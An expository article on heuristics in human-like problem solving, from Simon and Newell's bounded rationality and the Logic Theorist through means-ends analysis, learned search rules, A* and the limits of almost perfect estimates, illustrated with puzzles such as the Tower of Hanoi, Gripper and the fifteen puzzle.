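# Heuristics in human-like problem solving by AI: how they guide choices and why errors remain

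## Problems, search and rules of thumb

A heuristic is a rule for favouring some options over others that takes little effort to apply but is not guaranteed to be right. A lost hiker who keeps heading downhill to find a road is using one, and so is a chess program that examines captures before other moves. Artificial intelligence depends on such rules because most interesting problems have far more possibilities than a person or computer could check. Much of the modern study of heuristics goes back to the 1950s, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell began writing programs meant to solve problems the way people do. The first of these, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic. Researchers still use much of the vocabulary from that work.

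### States, operators and paths

In *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence?*, the psychologists Hélie and Pizlo define a problem as a situation in which someone seeks a goal without knowing how to reach it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a stack of discs sits on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the rightmost peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. A *state* is one arrangement of the discs on the pegs. An *operator* is an action that turns one state into another, here moving the top disc of one peg to another peg. The *goal* is the state with every disc on the rightmost peg. The *problem space* is the set of states the solver can reach, together with the operators that connect them.

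Each disc can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order on each peg, so the space has only 3⁴ = 81 states with four discs and 243 with five. Yet Simon and Newell report in *Human Problem Solving* that adults have real trouble with four discs and that most people find five very hard.

Part of the difficulty is that a solver must search through paths, and there are many more paths than states. If every state offers *b* choices and the solution takes *d* steps, there are *b* to the power *d* paths to consider. Almost every state of the Tower offers three legal moves, and the shortest solution for four discs takes fifteen, so there are up to 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible move sequences. Most of them revisit states, because the puzzle has only 81. A program that lists the states it has visited therefore has at most 81 to examine, but a person working without pencil and paper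 cannot keep that list.

The list doesn't help in larger problems either. Simon estimated in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that sixteen moves of a chess middle game, eight by each player, have about 10²⁴ legal continuations. That is roughly 32 choices per move. A computer checking a billion continuations a second would need more than 30 million years to check them all. Because of this combinatorial growth, a computer a thousand times faster would get only two moves further in the same time.

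An algorithm that guarantees its result avoids the risk of error, but it often takes more time than anyone has. Exhaustive search, for example, will find a solution if one exists, given enough time, and can find the best one by comparing all the solutions. Some problems have guaranteed methods that take less work. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can move any stack by moving everything except the largest disc to the spare peg, moving the largest disc to its destination, and then moving the rest on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. This method always works and uses the fewest possible moves.

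A solver who has not discovered the procedure might fall back on a heuristic such as "prefer moves that put a disc on the right-hand peg". It sounds sensible and takes almost no effort to apply. With four discs, however, it gives the wrong first move, because the shortest solution starts by putting the smallest disc on the middle peg. A solver who starts by putting that disc on the right-hand peg needs at least sixteen moves.

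Heuristics can help only because most problem spaces have some structure. A good combination lock has none. A near miss feels the same as any other failure, so nobody can do better than trying the combinations one by one. On a hillside, going up is usually progress towards the top, and as Simon and Newell point out, the time the climb takes depends on the hill's height and steepness, not its area. But always going up can also lead a climber to the wrong peak. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, contrasts Nob Hill in San Francisco with Mount Whitney, the highest peak in California. Someone who walks uphill until there is no more uphill may well stop at the top of Nob Hill and never reach Mount Whitney.

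### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Simon came to this subject from economics and the study of organisations. The economic theory of the time assumed a chooser who knows all the alternatives, can work out what follows from each, and can rank the results on a single scale. Simon objected in 1955 that there was no evidence that people do, or even can, perform these computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed replacing this theory with *bounded rationality*, behaviour that is reasonable given the information and computing power the chooser really has. The term has since broadened, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality, some describing how people decide and others prescribing how they should.

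In a Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) based an account of choice on two ideas, search and *satisficing*. The chooser sets an aspiration, a level that counts as good enough, looks through the alternatives as they turn up, and takes the first one that reaches it. Simon's early example was the sale of a house, where offers arrive one at a time and the owner has to answer each before seeing the next. An owner who has settled on $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer at or above that figure, without having to forecast whether a higher bid, such as $25,000, might come the following week. Aspirations rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, so a seller who starts out too hopeful does not have to wait forever.

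Economists replied that satisficing is ordinary maximisation once the cost of searching is included, since a fully rational seller would keep looking for offers until the cost of one more look exceeded the expected gain. George Stigler made this argument in 1961 about buying a used car. Simon had worked out the same equivalence five years earlier, but he did not think it rescued the theory, because the seller now has to estimate the costs and returns of searching on top of a problem that was already too hard. Simon's objection seems right about how people decide, but it leaves open how much they lose by deciding that way. Milton Friedman thought the gap between the satisfactory and the best was of no great importance, while Simon thought it mattered a great deal. Settling that disagreement requires measuring the gap separately for each kind of problem.

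Another way to settle for good enough is to find the exact optimum of a simplified problem. Simon and three colleagues did this for a factory that had to plan production under uncertain demand. They assumed that all the costs followed quadratic curves, which reduced the best plan to a simple linear formula. The formula is optimal for the model but at best satisfactory for the real factory, because the real costs only roughly follow the curves.

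### What "human-like" means

A program can reach the same answers as a person by different means, so "human-like" is more useful for describing the method than the output. People solve problems with little search, a great deal of knowledge and a very small working memory.

When people think aloud while solving problems, they show how little they search. Simon and Newell estimate that a person visits about ten states a minute. At that rate, a space of a few thousand states is effectively infinite, so people limit their search. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* lists several ways researchers think they do this: dropping a whole branch as soon as one state on it seems unpromising, following only a few likely routes, or following many routes but only to a limited depth. In a rough experiment in 1955, Simon tried selective search on two chess positions and reduced the 10²⁴ continuations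 to fewer than 100 lines.

Limited memory shapes much of how people search for solutions. Simon wrote in 1996 that people can hold about seven familiar items for immediate use, or about two if another task interrupts them, and that storing a new item in long-term memory takes around eight seconds. Hélie and Pizlo give a range of four to seven items for immediate use in young adults. This limit affects how chess players look ahead. They follow one line of play until they can judge the resulting position, then return to the position on the board and start another line. Simon and Newell note that it is more efficient to keep a list of all the promising positions found so far and always continue from the best one. MATER, a program for finding checkmates that Simon wrote with George Baylor, worked that way, but people lack the memory to do so.

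Chess experts use knowledge to narrow their search. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes a theory in which experts have memorized many typical groups of three or four pieces, along with larger patterns, and linked them to the moves that usually go with them. In this theory, a familiar pattern brings a candidate move to mind before any search starts. Experts still search, but they don't examine every possibility along the way. *Approximate planning in spatial search* cites studies of chess and four-in-a-row in which stronger players looked further ahead than weaker ones. A chess program that examines millions of positions for each move may use many heuristics, but its method is not human-like in this sense.

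### Three kinds of error

People use the word "error" for at least three different outcomes of a heuristic, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes the solver finds no solution although one exists, but it can at least detect that something has gone wrong. Time or memory may run out, as it does for most people who try the Tower with more than five discs, or the heuristic may rule out every route to the solution. Suppose the solver hardens "prefer moves that put a disc on the right-hand peg", which added only one extra move, into "never take a disc off the right-hand peg". The four-disc puzzle then becomes impossible, because smaller discs must pass through that peg before the largest can settle there.

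A valid but poor solution is harder to notice. The travelling salesperson problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow 19!/2 different tours, about 6 × 10¹⁶, and trying one a second would take nearly two billion years. Hélie and Pizlo report that people draw a tour close to the shortest in about a minute, and that sixty cities take them about three minutes. People probably see clusters of neighbouring cities, choose an order for the clusters, and then order the cities within each one, where a mistake adds little to the total length. The resulting tour is valid but probably not the shortest. Poor solutions become more common as problems need more foresight. In the Tower of London, a relative of the Hanoi puzzle, people exceed the minimum number of moves by more when the puzzle requires deeper planning. After finishing, they cannot tell that they used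 extra moves unless they know the minimum.

The remaining kind of error is a wrong answer that the solver takes for a right one. For example, a chess player may aim for a position they think is winning when it is actually losing. The player has no more reason to recheck this judgement than a correct one. Psychologists have catalogued many systematic mistakes of this sort as cognitive biases.

### Guiding a search and supplying an answer

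Whether a bad heuristic wastes time or produces a false answer depends largely on what happens after the solver has applied it.

In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the addition has to come out right. The other nine letters can be assigned to the remaining nine digits in 9! = 362,880 ways. A person trying five a minute without sleep would need about fifty days to try them all. Simon and Newell found that many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less, and that those who succeed fill in the letters in roughly the same order.

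They work on whichever column is closest to being solved. The rightmost column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries to the left. In another column, O + E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9. Since 0 is taken, E is 9. In the column L + L, the carried 1 makes R odd, and the leftmost column, 5 + G, makes R greater than 5. Since 9 is taken, R must be 7. After a few more steps, only the letters N, B and O and the digits 2, 3 and 6 are left to match. The solution is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

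The rule about columns helps a solver find that answer sooner, but a worse order would lead to the same digits. The addition shows that they are correct, and anyone can redo it. Simon shows that even a plain right-to-left procedure, which abandons an assignment once it contradicts the arithmetic, needs a tree of only 68 branches. In CROSS + ROADS = DANGER the column rule saves less work, but a wrong set of digits still fails to add up. A heuristic that only orders the search can slow it down, while one that discards options can also miss the solution. Even then, checking the addition would expose a wrong answer.

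Hélie and Pizlo describe an experiment by Mueller and Dunlosky in which the experimenters falsely told participants that blue is a calmer colour and easier for the eye to process. The participants then rated how well they would learn various items, and they gave higher ratings to the blue ones, although the colour should have made no real difference. They applied the cue directly to their judgements, without a sum that had to come out right before they could give a rating. The error in the rule therefore became an error in the answer, and it pushed in the same direction each time.

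The same rule of thumb can guide a search or supply the answer. Hélie and Pizlo give the example of someone who prefers a familiar-looking ham to a green egg. Familiarity guides the search if the person uses it only to choose which food to inspect first, but it supplies the answer if the person eats the ham because it looks familiar.

Many real cases fall in between, because the solver can check only part of what they wanted. Anyone can quickly confirm that a twenty-city tour visits every city once, but confirming that no shorter tour exists is far harder. Someone who drew the tour in a minute has only the heuristic as a reason to think it is the shortest.

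## Choosing steps that reduce the difference from the goal

Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1955 and 1956. They gave it theorems to prove from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive the laws of "not", "or" and "if" from five axioms. Finding a proof is a search through a problem space in which the states are formulas, the operators are rules of inference, and the goal is the theorem.

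### Working backwards from a theorem

A program could look for a proof by deriving everything that follows from the axioms in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on until it reaches the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum procedure because it seemed to them about as sensible as putting monkeys at typewriters to reproduce the books in the museum. The search is exhaustive, so it eventually finds a proof if one exists, but hardly any of the formulas it derives have anything to do with the theorem.

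The Logic Theorist started from the theorem it had to prove and looked for a known result that would yield it. If substituting expressions for the variables in an axiom or earlier theorem produced the theorem, the proof was finished. Otherwise the program looked for a known result of the form "if A, then B" where B matched the theorem, and tried to prove A instead. Logicians call this step detachment. If the theorem had the form "if A, then C", the program could also chain, by finding a known result "if A, then B" and trying to prove "if B, then C".

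The proof of theorem 2.55 is an example of this. With → for "implies", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the theorem is ¬p → ((p ∨ q) → q). An earlier theorem, 2.53, is (A ∨ B) → (¬A → B). Substituting p for A and (p ∨ q) → q for B makes the second half of 2.53 identical to 2.55, so the program only has to prove the first half, p ∨ ((p ∨ q) → q), which is theorem 2.25 and already available to it. In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) ran a 1963 version of the program, which found this proof after generating only three subproblems. Two of them were rewordings of the theorem that the proof did not use.

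Working backwards saves effort because few known results have a second half that fits a given theorem, while working forwards from the axioms produces endless formulas. However, it does not guarantee that a proof will be found. The Logic Theorist, running on the RAND Corporation's JOHNNIAC computer, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter, whereas the British Museum procedure would eventually have proved all 52. The program could use every earlier theorem in each attempt, including those it had failed to prove, so one failure did not cause the next.

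The Logic Theorist's methods could not produce some of the missing proofs. A person can prove theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, by taking the earlier theorem p ∨ ¬p, noticing that ¬p implies ¬¬¬p, and replacing one with the other. The Logic Theorist could never prove this theorem because it had no method for replacing part of an "or" statement with something that part implies. It also failed on theorem 2.31, which says that p ∨ (q ∨ r) implies (p ∨ q) ∨ r. Other possible proofs went unexplored because of limits on effort. The 1956 version stopped taking on new subproblems once it had made more than 50 attempts at substitution.

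Small changes in the program altered which theorems it proved. Simon's wife, children and graduate students had acted out the 1956 version by hand, and Moews and Shrager were probably the first to run it on a machine. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems, but only after Moews repaired several faults. One of these made the program repeatedly replace a variable with an expression containing that same variable. The 1963 version proved 33 theorems, plus two by doubtful steps.

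One of the doubtful proofs was of theorem 2.13, which was supposedly impossible to prove. The 1963 program had a faulty chaining rule that let it replace the second half of a statement with anything that half implied. This is valid in an "or" statement, but the program would also have done it in an "if and only if" statement, where it can turn a truth into a falsehood. A poor heuristic only slowed the Logic Theorist down or made it miss a proof, because the rules of inference still governed every step, but a fault in those rules could make it accept a false theorem.

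### Means-ends analysis

Newell, Shaw and Simon went on to study how people prove theorems. According to Moews and Shrager, *means-ends analysis* was among the strategies they observed and added to their model. It became the central method of their next program, the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they began in 1957. The method works as follows:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find a difference between them.
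2. Choose an operator that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the operator's conditions hold, apply it. If one of them does not, make that condition a subgoal and go back to step 1 to achieve it.
4. After applying the operator, compare the new state with the goal, and repeat until no difference remains.

In the four-disc Tower of Hanoi, with the discs numbered 1 to 4 from smallest to largest, the biggest difference at the start is that disc 4 is on the wrong peg. Moving it to the right-hand peg would remove that difference, but discs 1, 2 and 3 must first be on the middle peg, so getting them there becomes the subgoal. Disc 3 can move to the middle peg only if discs 1 and 2 are on the right-hand peg, and disc 2 can move to the right-hand peg only if disc 1 is on the middle peg. Nothing blocks disc 1, so the solver moves it to the middle peg, which is the correct first move. The heuristic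 "prefer moves that put a disc on the right-hand peg" would wrongly move disc 1 to the right-hand peg.

The method finds it only by dealing with the largest disc first. A solver that started with the smallest disc would make the same mistake as that rule. GPS relied on its users for this kind of information. They ranked the differences by importance and supplied a table showing which operators reduce which differences. The procedure was general, but its success depended partly on this information.

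GPS solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but real-world problems had too many possible paths for it to search. Langley (2016), in *An Architectural Account of Variation in Problem Solving and Execution*, notes that people use means-ends analysis on the Tower of Hanoi but search forwards from the current position in chess. One likely reason is that the Tower has a single, fully specified goal state, while many chess positions count as checkmate, so a player in the middle of a game has no definite target to compare the board with.

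### When subgoals interfere

Means-ends analysis works well when a solver can achieve one part of the goal and leave it alone while working on the next. A problem with three blocks shows what happens when the parts interfere with each other. Block C is on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The solver may move only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on top of it.

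Suppose the solver begins with "A on B". C is in the way, so it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then turns to "B on C", but A is on top of B. The solver has to take A off, put B on C, and put A back on B, which makes five moves in all.

Beginning with "B on C" takes seven moves, although it looks better because one move achieves it. That move leaves A at the bottom of a stack, with C and B on top. To put A on B, the solver first has to move B to the table and then C. B is then on the table under A, so the solver must remove A, put B on C and put A on B again.

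The shortest solution has three moves: put C on the table, B on C, and A on B. Completing the two subgoals one after the other, in either order, doesn't produce this plan, because the work on "A on B" has to be split, with C moved before B is placed on C and A moved afterwards. Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose planning program HACKER ran into it in the early 1970s. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, and a program that tried them all would find the three-move plan at once, so the difficulty doesn't come from the size of the problem.

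Later planners fixed this weakness by delaying decisions about order. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, from 1975, was an early example. Such a planner starts with two steps, "put A on B" and "put B on C", and leaves their order open. It then checks whether any step would block another. Putting A on B would cover B, and a covered block cannot move, so "put B on C" has to come first. A also needs to be clear, so the planner adds "move C to the table". This step has to come before "put B on C", which would cover C. These two constraints leave only one possible order, the three-move solution.

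This approach takes memory, because the planner must track every unordered step and every possible conflict. A person who can hold only a handful of items in mind would struggle to do the same on a large problem.

### Moving away from the goal

People show a related weakness when they have to move away from a goal in order to reach it. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) describes a puzzle in which three men, Large, Medium and Small, want to cross a river. They weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and their boat holds 200 pounds. Medium and Small must cross together, and one of them must bring the boat back for Large. After Large crosses alone, the other must go back for the one left behind. The number of men on the far bank therefore goes from two to one, to two, to one, and finally to three. A solver who refused to let anyone leave the far bank would be stuck after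 the first crossing.

VanLehn gave the puzzle to a nine-year-old girl, referred to as Cathy. From what she said aloud, VanLehn inferred that she represented each state only by which bank each man and the boat were on, and that she had one operator, sailing. She never mentioned an overloaded boat. She had apparently worked out from the instructions that only four boatloads were possible, and she considered no others. A solver's understanding of the instructions therefore determines, before the search begins, which differences and operators are available.

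A harder version has three hobbits, three orcs and a boat that holds two. The orcs must never outnumber the hobbits on a bank that has hobbits. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. After the fifth, two hobbits and two orcs are on the far side. The next crossing has to take one hobbit and one orc back, which leaves only two of the six travellers across.

In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist John Thomas found that people slowed down and made more mistakes at this point. They seem reluctant to give up progress, even when the only alternative is to undo the previous crossing. The number of options can't explain the difficulty, because the rules allow only two moves there.

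However, some of the extra time and errors may come from checking which moves are legal. The boat can carry one or two passengers of two kinds, which allows five different loads, and at this point three of them break the rule about orcs. Psychologists have also disagreed about whether a general preference for progress, adjusted by experience, is enough to explain such behaviour, or whether people also use rules specific to the puzzle.

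### How far general rules go

Means-ends analysis needs only a goal and a description of the operators, so a solver can try it on an unfamiliar task. In *Bounded rationality in problem solving*, Langley, Pearce and colleagues (2014) point out that most research on heuristics has focused on rules for particular kinds of problem, which someone facing a new task does not have. They asked whether general rules alone could make up for limited search capacity.

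The program FPS, short for Flexible Problem Solver, works in a repeating cycle. It selects a problem, chooses an operator, splits the problem into two subproblems, and then checks for failure and for success. The first subproblem is to reach a state in which the operator can act, and the second is to get from the result to the goal.

Researchers can change the rule FPS uses at any of these stages without changing the others. With one group of settings it does means-ends analysis, and with another it searches forwards. This makes FPS useful for comparing heuristics, because researchers can test two rules in the same program on the same problems. If they used a separate program for each rule, a difference in results might come from some unrelated difference between the programs.

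Langley and colleagues tested two domain-independent criteria for guiding search and concluded that such heuristics can make problem solving "far more tractable". They described the results more cautiously as "generally consistent" with their claim that general heuristics offset the drawbacks of bounded rationality. This is good evidence that a solver without special knowledge can do much better than blind search, but it does not mean that the same general rule will help everywhere. Langley also reports that in tests of FPS on the Tower of Hanoi and logistics problems, domain-specific knowledge reduced the search and made the problems manageable.

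*The Need for Different Domain-Independent Heuristics* directly tests whether any one general rule is best by giving the planner PRODIGY three general heuristics of increasing complexity. In one family of artificial domains, one heuristic is more efficient than the other two. The paper then constructs another simple domain, in which the heuristic that seemed the worst beats the other two.

A general heuristic can use only the features that all problems share, such as how many goals a step achieves or how many of its conditions are unmet. Neither count shows whether two goals will interfere with each other. In the three-block problem, putting B on C is the wrong first move, even though it achieves a goal at once and has no unmet conditions. The right first move is to put C on the table, which achieves no part of the stated goal.

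Someone who knows about blocks can use a better rule, which is to build from the bottom up. They put a block on another only when everything underneath is in its final position, and until then they move any block that is in the way to the table. This rule gives the three-move solution immediately and works for any number of blocks. It never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves, because every misplaced block has to move at least once and the rule moves none of them more than twice. However, the rule is specific to blocks and doesn't help with other problems, such as crossing a river.

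General heuristics have improved a great deal since GPS, mostly through numerical estimates of the distance to the goal. Until recently, the best ones came from decades of work by planning researchers. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had a language model repeatedly modify heuristics written in C++, building new ones from an archive of earlier candidates. Some of the resulting general heuristics outperformed the best hand-designed ones. This method moves much of the work of inventing a heuristic from people to a program, but the planner still uses the heuristic to guide a search.

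### Learning rules for a particular problem

Solvers can also develop specific rules from their experience with general ones. VanLehn describes a broader hypothesis that expertise lets people replace search with recognition, which fits the chess expert's use of familiar patterns. On this view, explaining an expert's skill means explaining how the expert learned it.

*Learning to Search* (Langley, 1985) describes SAGE, a program built to model that change. SAGE consists of *production rules*, if-then rules that act when their conditions match the contents of working memory. It begins with broad rules that propose almost any legal move. As it searches, it judges which moves were good or bad and uses those judgements to create and strengthen more selective rules.

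Judging which moves are good is the difficult part. Once a solver has reached the goal, it can mark the moves on the solution path as good and the moves that led off that path as bad. On a large problem, though, a solver with only weak rules may never reach the goal, so it also needs to learn during the search. Langley lists several signs of a bad move that appear during the search. The move may return to an earlier state, reach a state by a longer route than one already found, lead to a dead end, or break a rule of the puzzle. These signs show only that one move is worse than another. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a move that doesn't return to an earlier position may still lead away from the shortest solution.

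Even with a complete solution, a solver can learn to avoid a correct move. Suppose a three-disc puzzle allows the solver to finish on either of the two empty pegs. There are then two equally short solutions, which begin with different moves. A solver that stops after finding one will mark the first move of the other as bad, and nothing in the solution it found will reveal the mistake. Langley notes that Tom Mitchell and colleagues dealt with this in their program LEX by searching further before deciding that a move was bad.

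After judging the moves, SAGE compares cases in which a rule proposed a good move with cases in which it proposed a bad one, looks for a condition that separates them, and adds that condition to a new version of the rule. (Soar, a cognitive architecture, creates new rules differently, by storing the results of solved subgoals.) One condition can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving the same disc twice in a row is always wasteful, because the two moves either cancel out or amount to a single move. A solver that rules this out has a choice only when it moves the smallest disc. In the four-disc puzzle, this reduces the number of possible fifteen-move sequences from up to 14 million to 256.

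SAGE learned useful rules in six domains. It improved on the problems it practised, and the rules also helped on larger versions of the same tasks. SAGE could apply them to a different starting position or goal in only one case. If a rule for choosing which disc to move doesn't depend on where the discs need to end up, it may be right for one goal and wrong for another.

Learned rules also take time to use because the solver has to find the relevant ones among those it has stored. In experiments with DAEDALUS, a later program that combined means-ends analysis with a growing memory of past plans, learning shortened the search and improved the solutions. But retrieving the stored plans took more computation, and the program solved fewer problems.

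## Estimating the distance to the goal

Means-ends analysis compares a state with the goal and picks a difference to work on. Most planning programs now reduce the comparison to a single number. An *evaluation function*, usually written *h*, estimates the distance from a state to the goal. If every action counts equally, this distance is the number of moves left. The program uses the estimates to choose which state to examine next.

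Good estimates often come from solving an easier version of the problem. In the fifteen puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square. The usual estimate is the *Manhattan distance*. The program counts the rows and columns between each tile's current square and its proper one, then adds up the counts. Geffner, in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with showing that this sum is the exact number of moves needed to solve a relaxed puzzle, which drops the rule that a tile can only move into an empty square. Any solution to the real puzzle also solves the relaxed one, so the estimate is never too high.

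A planner can relax a problem automatically by assuming that no action makes a true fact false. In a standard test problem called Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls, four in this example, from one room to another. If picking up a ball did not fill an arm, and the robot still counted as being in a room after leaving it, the robot could pick up all four balls, move once and drop them, which takes nine actions. The real task takes eleven, because the robot has to go back for the second pair.

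The FF heuristic uses this relaxation. It comes from Fast Forward, a planner that Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is itself hard, so FF uses any relaxed plan it can find quickly. Its estimate can therefore be too high.

### Greedy search and A*

*Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet expanded, where expanding a state means generating every state one action away. It always expands the state with the lowest *h*, and it stops when that state is a goal. It ignores the length of the path to each state.

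A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, does take account of it. It expands the state with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to that state. The sum estimates the cost of a complete solution that passes through the state.

Suppose a driver wants the shortest road to a town and uses straight-line distance as *h*. One road runs 4 km to a village that is 1 km from the town in a straight line, but a river lies between them and the road onward is 9 km. Another road runs 3 km to a farm that is 3 km from the town in a straight line and 4 km by road. Greedy search expands the village first, because 1 is less than 3, then reaches the town by the onward road and returns a route of 13 km.

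A* also starts with the village, since its total is 4 + 1 = 5 and the farm's is 3 + 3 = 6. This gives a 13 km route to the town, but A* continues because the farm's total is lower than 13. Expanding the farm gives a 7 km route, which A* returns.

### A guarantee and its price

An estimate is *admissible* if it is never higher than the true remaining distance to the goal. Straight-line distance is admissible for roads, and Manhattan distance for the fifteen puzzle. With an admissible estimate, any solution A* returns is a shortest one.

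To see why, let *C* be the lowest cost of any solution, and suppose A* is about to return one with a higher cost.

1. Take any cheapest path from the start to the goal. The list must contain some state *n* on this path that A* has already reached at the lowest possible cost. At first *n* is the start, and whenever A* expands *n*, the next state on the path takes its place.
2. For this state, *g* plus the true remaining cost is exactly *C*. Since *h* is no higher than the true remaining cost, *f* is at most *C*.
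3. At a goal the remaining cost is zero, so *h* is zero and *f* is the full cost of the solution, which is more than *C*.
4. A* always takes the lowest *f*, so it would have expanded *n* before accepting the more expensive solution. The assumption was therefore wrong.

The proof requires A* to update a state's *g* whenever it finds a shorter route to that state, but the estimate need not be accurate. An estimate of zero everywhere is admissible, though it gives the search no guidance.

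*Weighted A** gives up part of this guarantee to save time. It uses *f* = *g* + *w* × *h*, where *w* is greater than 1, so the estimated distance counts for more relative to the cost already incurred. By the same argument, the new *f* for the state *n* is at most *w* times the sum of *g* and the true remaining cost, which is *w* × *C*. Weighted A* therefore never returns a solution that costs more than *w* times as much as the cheapest one.

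Weighted A* can find solutions much shorter than its guaranteed maximum length. Wilt and Ruml (2011), in *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs*, ran all three methods on one position of the fifteen puzzle. A* expanded 76,599 states and found the shortest solution, which takes 28 moves. Weighted A* with a weight of 3 expanded 19,800 states and found a solution of 34 moves, against a guaranteed maximum of 84. Greedy search expanded only 881 states, but its solution took 168 moves. All three solutions were valid, because each program made only legal moves.

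### Almost perfect estimates

The guarantee for A* does not limit how long the search takes, and even a very accurate estimate may not keep it short. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, studied an estimate far better than planners usually have. It equals the true remaining cost of each state minus a small constant, such as 1 or 3, but never falls below zero. They proved that, in several common test problems, A* with this *almost perfect* estimate must still expand a number of states that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

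Their clearest example is Gripper. With four balls, the number of reachable states is easy to count:

- If the robot's arms are empty, each ball is in one of two rooms, which gives 2⁴ = 16 arrangements.
- If it holds one ball, there are four choices of ball, two choices of arm and 2³ = 8 arrangements of the other balls, or 64 in all.
- If it holds two, there are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to fill the arms and 2² = 4 arrangements of the other balls, or 48 in all.

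These add up to 128. The robot can be in either room, so there are 256 states.

The shortest plan takes eleven actions. The robot picks up two balls, moves, and drops them, which takes five actions. It then goes back, which takes one, and does the same with the other two balls in five more. If the estimate were perfect, every state on a shortest plan would have an *f* of 11, and a program that broke ties well could go straight to the goal.

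If the estimate is 1 too low, each of these states has an *f* of 10. A* cannot accept a plan of eleven actions while such a state remains on its list, because a plan of ten actions might pass through it. The robot can take any two balls first, hold each in either arm, and pick them up and drop them in any order. This gives 384 different plans of eleven actions, which together pass through 126 of the 256 states. A* must expand all of those states except the goal, so it expands at least 125.

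With an error of 3, A* must also expand states on plans that are slightly too long. For example, if the robot carries only one ball on its first trip, the whole task takes thirteen actions. The states on such a plan have an *f* of 13 − 3 = 10, so A* must expand those fewer than eleven actions from the start. The minimum rises to 246 of the 256 states, so the estimate hardly helps. With sixteen balls, A* must expand at least 5,046,269 states if the error is 1 and 10,092,510 if it is 3.

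Real estimates are usually worse than this. For sixteen balls, the relaxed plan described earlier has 33 actions, while the shortest real plan has 47. Helmert and Röger report that two of the best optimal planners of the time solved no more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks, and that breadth-first search, which uses no estimate, solved the same 8 quickly. Fast Forward solved all 20 in a few milliseconds because it did not have to find the shortest plan. Finding a good plan for Gripper is easy, but optimal planners spend nearly all their effort proving that no shorter plan exists.

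The same thing happens in problems without identical objects. In one of Helmert and Röger's examples, the top block of a tower has to go to the bottom. The solver must take the whole tower apart, and it can stack the other blocks in many different combinations of smaller towers along the way without adding a move. With an error of 1, A* must expand at least 9 states for a tower of four blocks and 2,605,384 for a tower of fourteen.

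These findings seem to contradict Ira Pohl's 1977 proof that if the error never exceeds a constant, A*'s work grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. But Pohl assumed that there is a single goal state and that no two routes lead to the same state. In Gripper, a huge number of routes lead to the same states.

Helmert and Röger's result applies to programs that rely only on expanding states and on admissible estimates. It does not cover a program that recognises the balls as interchangeable, which can solve Gripper tasks of any size in a reasonable time. It also does not cover planners that translate the problem into a logical formula, or planners that accept any valid plan. The proofs for the lift and block problems cover only families of difficult tasks, so the average case remains open. Even so, they show that improving the estimate is not always the best way to speed up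 an optimal planner.

### When some actions cost more than others

Helmert and Röger assumed that every action costs the same. When costs vary, one bad estimate can trap a search for a long time. Wilt and Ruml showed this by changing the cost of moving a tile in the fifteen-puzzle position described above.

In that position, tiles 14 and 15 have to change places. The shortest solution takes 28 moves, but the Manhattan distance is only 4 because it ignores that the tiles are in each other's way. One of them has to move aside first. Suppose it is tile 14. If each move costs 1, moving it aside adds 1 to *g* and 1 to *h*, so *f* rises by 2. If the cost of a move is the number on the tile, *f* rises by 28. If the cost is the square of that number, *f* rises by 392.

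Before A* can expand the state with tile 14 out of the way, it has to expand every state with a lower *f*. It can reach many of them by moving low-numbered tiles, which adds little to the path cost. A* expanded 76,599 states when all moves had the same cost and 482,948 when the cost was the tile's number. When the cost was the square of that number, A* ran out of memory after expanding more than 3.5 million states. Under the same three cost schemes, greedy search expanded 881, 36,932 and 1,156,044 states. The legal moves and the starting position were the same each time.

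Wilt and Ruml also derived a formula for this effect. Suppose that a state's estimate is too low by ε, that the cheapest action costs δ, and that *b* actions of this cost are always available. If the estimate never changes by more than the cost of an action, each cheap action raises *f* by at most 2δ, so the error adds at least *b*^(ε/(2δ)) states to the search. With two cheap actions and an error of 40, the minimum is 4 states if each cheap action costs 10, but more than a million if each costs 1.

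The formula assumes that the low-cost actions keep leading to new states. On a road map or a grid, these actions soon lead back to places the program has already visited, so the trap stays small. Wilt and Ruml found that greedy search and weighted A* performed well on large grids, where neighbouring squares also had similar costs.

For the other problems, they recommend estimating the number of actions left as well as the cost. On 100 fifteen puzzles in which a move cost the cube of the tile's number, greedy search failed on at least one puzzle, as did weighted A* at every weight they tried. A search that used only the estimated number of actions solved them all very quickly. Using both estimates took nearly four times as long, but the solutions cost less than a fifth as much on average.

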